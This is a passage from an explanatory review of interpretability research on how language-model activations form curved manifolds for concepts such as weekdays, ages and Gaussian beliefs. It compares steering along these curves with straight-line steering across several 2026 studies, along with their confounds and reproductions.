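Tasks that seem one-dimensional may have a similar second dimension. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The average activations formed a stack of rings instead of one ring, and the model was less confident when adding more days. The distance between two weekdays in activation space could therefore depend on the model's confidence.

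### The mountain car

The network that predicts frames of a car in a valley gave a correlation of 0.996 between distances along the two curves, compared with 0.06 for chords. But the network has no output that gives probabilities for positions. Wurgaft and colleagues constructed one from the activations themselves:

$$p_b(v)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *v* is an activation, the μ_b are points on the activation curve at evenly spaced positions of the car, and τ = 0.5.

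This definition makes an isometry likely whatever the network has learned. Consider a stretch of the curve that is nearly straight, where the points μ_b are close together and locally evenly spaced. Moving a small distance *ds* along it changes the logarithm of each probability by *ds*/τ, upwards for points ahead and downwards for points behind. The resulting Hellinger distance is

$$\frac{ds}{2\sqrt2\,\tau}\approx0.71\,ds$$

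which is the same everywhere on such a stretch. The two curves therefore have proportional lengths by construction, except where the activation curve bends sharply or comes close to itself.

The search from outputs back to activations has the same problem. The optimised paths were 0.29 from the activation curve on average, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But the constructed output depends on the activation's distances to 128 known points, which are enough to locate it in 64 dimensions, much as distances to satellites locate a GPS receiver. An activation whose output matches that of a point on the curve must therefore be close to the curve.

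The predicted video frames are better evidence because the network produces them without this construction. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line made the car blur and then jump. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, adds that some straight lines cross the curve at another position, and the car then jumps there. So straight-line distance is a poor guide to the network's behaviour here, although the frames do not show the exact spacing along the curve.

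### The Shape of Beliefs

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied steering in a task where the ideal output is known. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next number closely matches the distribution. When the mean varies from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stays at 100, the activations form a smooth curve. They form another when the standard deviation varies and the mean stays at 500.

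They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 at the last layer. When they steered along a straight line, the standard deviation was much too large by the time the mean reached 500. When they followed the curve, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

The curvature alone does not explain this failure. A straight line at the last layer approximately multiplies the two output distributions, like the primal path of Park and colleagues. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the midpoint of the line gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Averaging the distributions instead would give a standard deviation of 224. The widening therefore probably occurs because the model's outputs are not exactly normal, for example because they put too much probability on numbers far from the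 mean.

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through the list. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation rose and took about 300 more numbers to settle, so its activations left the curve without any steering. Steering along the curve is a good way to change the mean while keeping the standard deviation fixed, but the model takes a different path when it moves from one belief to the other on its own.

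Sarfati and colleagues also tried to reconstruct activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding positions on the two curves, but failed. The additive model of superposition described earlier therefore does not fit this pair of concepts. The length of the curve for the mean may depend on the standard deviation, so the distance between two means may vary between prompts. They did not measure path lengths, and their study provides evidence about curvature and steering rather than isometry.

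A researcher who independently reproduced the study found the same curves and steering results, and the reconstruction failed again. Sarfati and colleagues had also trained linear probes to recognise particular means. They reported that interpolating between two probes closely approximates the probe for a mean in between, but the similarity was much lower in the reproduction, even with the original code. A reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer also disappeared when the researcher trained the probes differently. Neither problem affects the steering along the activation curve, which does not use probes.

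### A rerun with other distances

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four addition tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They restricted both straight-line and curve steering to the same 64 principal components, which removes one confound in the original comparison. They also trained an encoder network to map activations to points whose distances match the Hellinger distances between outputs, and used its pullback metric to find a third kind of path. The table gives the average Bhattacharyya distance from the output curve, so lower scores are again better.

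| Path | Part of the activation replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 64 components | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Curve through labelled averages | 64 components | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Path from the output-trained encoder | All 4,096 coordinates | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

In the rerun, the curve's advantage over straight lines almost disappeared, and the curve did slightly worse for months and ages. But this is weak evidence against Wurgaft and colleagues, because neither kind of steering worked well enough to show much about which path is better. For weekdays, the model's most likely next token was a weekday at only 4% of points on the straight lines and 5% on the curves.

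The larger number of prompts may explain the failure. Oozeer and colleagues wrote 21 versions of each question, which gave 1,029 prompts about weekdays instead of 49. The activations from these prompts can differ in many more than 64 directions, so changing 64 components may leave much of the original answer in place.

The encoder's path did much better for weekdays and months, but it replaced the whole activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and that they still need to test straight lines and curves with full replacement. For weekdays, they also calculated the pullback metric directly from the model, and the resulting paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the encoder is accurate. However, the paths would also agree if both had stayed close to a shared starting point, such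 as a straight line. Testing straight lines and curves with full replacement would help rule this out.

When the values were ages, the encoder's path produced only 14% of the intermediate answers, while the curve produced 95%. This is expected with direct Hellinger distances. If the outputs for ages 20, 30 and 60 barely overlap, 20 is almost as far from 30 as from 60, so the distances contain little information about the order of the ages.

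Oozeer and colleagues also tested PHATE, a density-based method, which is the closest any of these studies came to testing Isomap, t-SNE or UMAP. PHATE builds a neighbour graph, simulates random walks on it, and treats two points as close if walks from them tend to reach the same places. An encoder trained on PHATE distances did no better than a straight line. But this encoder was restricted to 64 components, and on the weekday data an encoder trained on output distances also did no better than a straight line under the same restriction. The restriction alone could explain the PHATE result, so we can conclude little from it about density-based distances.

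### Concepts without a known order

Weekdays and ages are convenient because their order is obvious and the model can give each one as an answer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) applies the same idea to personas, which have no agreed order. It divides the geodesic distance between two personas by their straight-line (chord) distance. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and about 1.57 for a semicircle. The straight and curved paths nearly coincide when the ratio is low, but when it is high, the straight line passes through regions with no observed personas, where the model becomes incoherent.

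The ratio is a practical way to decide when the choice of path matters. But if the geodesic distance comes from a neighbour graph, zigzags in the graph's paths can raise it and false links can lower it.

Finding such curves without labels would remove the main circularity in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. In May 2026, Goodfire described a curve that an unsupervised method had found in a language model. It runs from words that rhyme with "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". The common theme is hard to guess from the labels of the 23 sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve, such as "words beginning with 'Hor'". Goodfire left the details of the method for a later publication. The example suggests that the method can find an unexpected order, but Goodfire did not report whether distances along the curve match how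 similar the words sound.
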